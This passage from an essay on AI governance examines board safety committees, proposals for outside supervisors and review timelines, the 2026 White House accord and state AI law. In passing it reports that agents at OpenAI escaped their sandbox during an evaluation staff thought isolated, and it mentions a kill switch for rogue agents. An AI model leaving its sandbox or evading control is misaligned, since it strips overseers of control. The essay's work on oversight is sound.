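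The second proposal is for an outside supervisor with employee-level access and the power to halt training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set capability level, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. The embedded assessors at OpenAI have access but no power to stop work.

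This proposal would fill a real gap, but its list of powers needs work. At OpenAI in July, the agents got out of their sandbox by themselves while staff believed the evaluation was isolated. Nobody had decided to let them out, so a supervisor who could refuse permission for outside operation would never have received a request. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the power to order a short emergency stop for a later set of rules, but that power matters most in this kind of incident.

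Their third proposal is to publish two durations for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to complete a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. Suppose a developer starts each model as soon as the previous one is ready. If the second model takes 60 days to build and the review of the first takes 40, the findings arrive 20 days before the second model is ready. If the third model then takes 45 days to build and the review of the second takes 50, the third model is ready five days before that review is finished.

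This comparison is not meant to measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The more useful part of the proposal is a rule, published in advance, about which checks the developer must complete before taking the next step. Without that rule, the two numbers would only show how far the reviewers had fallen behind.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with several theories of governance and fifty examples of older institutions, from football referees to quarantine. The proposals are well argued, but the paper reports no trial of them at an AI company, so they still need testing. The researchers state that none of the theories shows that the measures will work, and that the fifty examples are illustrations, not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so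 they have an interest in its adoption.

### Delay and competitors

Managers will object that all this takes too long. Holding a model back for an extra month helps no one, and some delays last much longer. After *Metcalf*, the government had to start its review again. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002) reported that in December 2002 another panel of the same court rejected a federal assessment as inadequate and ruled that the tribe could not resume hunting. The second dispute was about the quality of the assessment, so earlier notice might not have prevented it, but no AI developer would accept a process that could last for years.

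The rights therefore need time limits, as French consultation has. The rights also cause less delay when the committee gets notice early, because its members can read while engineers finish the product and lawyers draft the terms of use. A two-week review that begins three weeks before the planned launch may not delay it, but one that begins the day before delays it by almost two weeks.

The objection about competitors is harder to answer. In the invented example, suppose that another company will release a similar model next week, and that people could do 80% of the same damage with it. Blocking the release would then prevent only $10 million of expected harm, which is less than the $20 million that blocking costs even before an announcement. In that case the committee should clear the model, and Anthropic is right that a careful developer cannot make the world safe by being the only one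 to stop.

This reasoning applies only to harm that the competitor's model would cause anyway. If a company's own agents might escape during testing, a competitor's release does not reduce the benefit of stopping them. Members should also ask the executives which competitor they mean, when its model is due, and how they know it is equally capable. If the answers are vague, members should give the argument little weight.

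Many of the rights hardly slow a company down, since telling the committee about a launch date, giving it the test results and recording an override takes only hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction, asking companies to publish their arrangements now but delaying binding stops on training and release until an agreed number of developers have signed up. The delay is fair to the first company to sign, but it also lets each company wait for the others.

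### Captured committees and unused vetoes

Even a powerful committee may come to see everything as management does. Its members get their information from the company, are fond of the people who work there, and may hope to be reappointed. Giving such a committee an approval right can make matters worse, because executives can cite its approval after something goes wrong. Independent pay and fixed terms reduce this risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the company, but they accept that the supervisor will always depend on the developer for access and often for expertise.

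It would also help to choose some members who are likely to disagree with one another, because their agreement would then carry more weight. Axon's board included former police chiefs as well as civil liberties specialists, and even members who had supported a police trial objected to the plan for schools.

Critics may add that a veto serves no purpose if nobody dares to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, FINMA used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A safety committee could similarly spend years asking for more information and never refuse a release.

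The number of refusals is a poor way to tell whether this is happening because managers may already be changing their plans to avoid a refusal, as with the SPD's votes. Counting the decisions that managers changed after a challenge is more useful, and Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the most informative number about control. OpenAI could publish it for the SSC without revealing any technical details.

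A committee could also practise by ordering an unannounced halt to a small training run once a year and timing how long the run takes to stop. Its members would learn whether the engineers recognise their authority and whether anyone tries to talk them out of it, and the company would lose perhaps an afternoon of computing time. Members who have stopped a run once will probably find it easier to stop a launch after its date has been made public.

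### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

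The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's wording, which sets out four layers. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures the company fixes any problems.

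This gives board committees some of what they need. Their information would come partly from an outside auditor, and the controls cover training as well as release, so a committee might hear about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the four layers give the committee no right to approve or delay a launch, and they set no deadline for telling it about one. A determined committee could argue that it can't "ensure" a repair without holding the release until it is done, but the chief executive could reply that the company will fix the problem in the next version.

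The accord also leaves much to each company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors could examine equally risky models and reach opposite conclusions without breaking any rule. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the Cato Institute think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

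A meeting between administration officials and the companies on 3 December set some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the January date they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. This is the weakest of the three deadlines, and the committee's first task will be to review arrangements that managers have already made.

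State rules are easier to enforce, but they apply unevenly. California can penalise a developer under its AI safety law for breaking the developer's own published framework, so a committee's rights would be easier to enforce if the company wrote them into that framework. The SSC's power to halt a release comes from OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware, which do not bind any other developer.

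By the start of October 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking such state laws, so companies can't be sure how long these rules will last.

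The subpoena in that report came the day after the companies signed the accord, as part of the attorney general's wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. A subpoena can only make a company hand over documents that exist. If OpenAI had required a written reason for continuing an evaluation after an alert, investigators could have asked for the one from 27 June.
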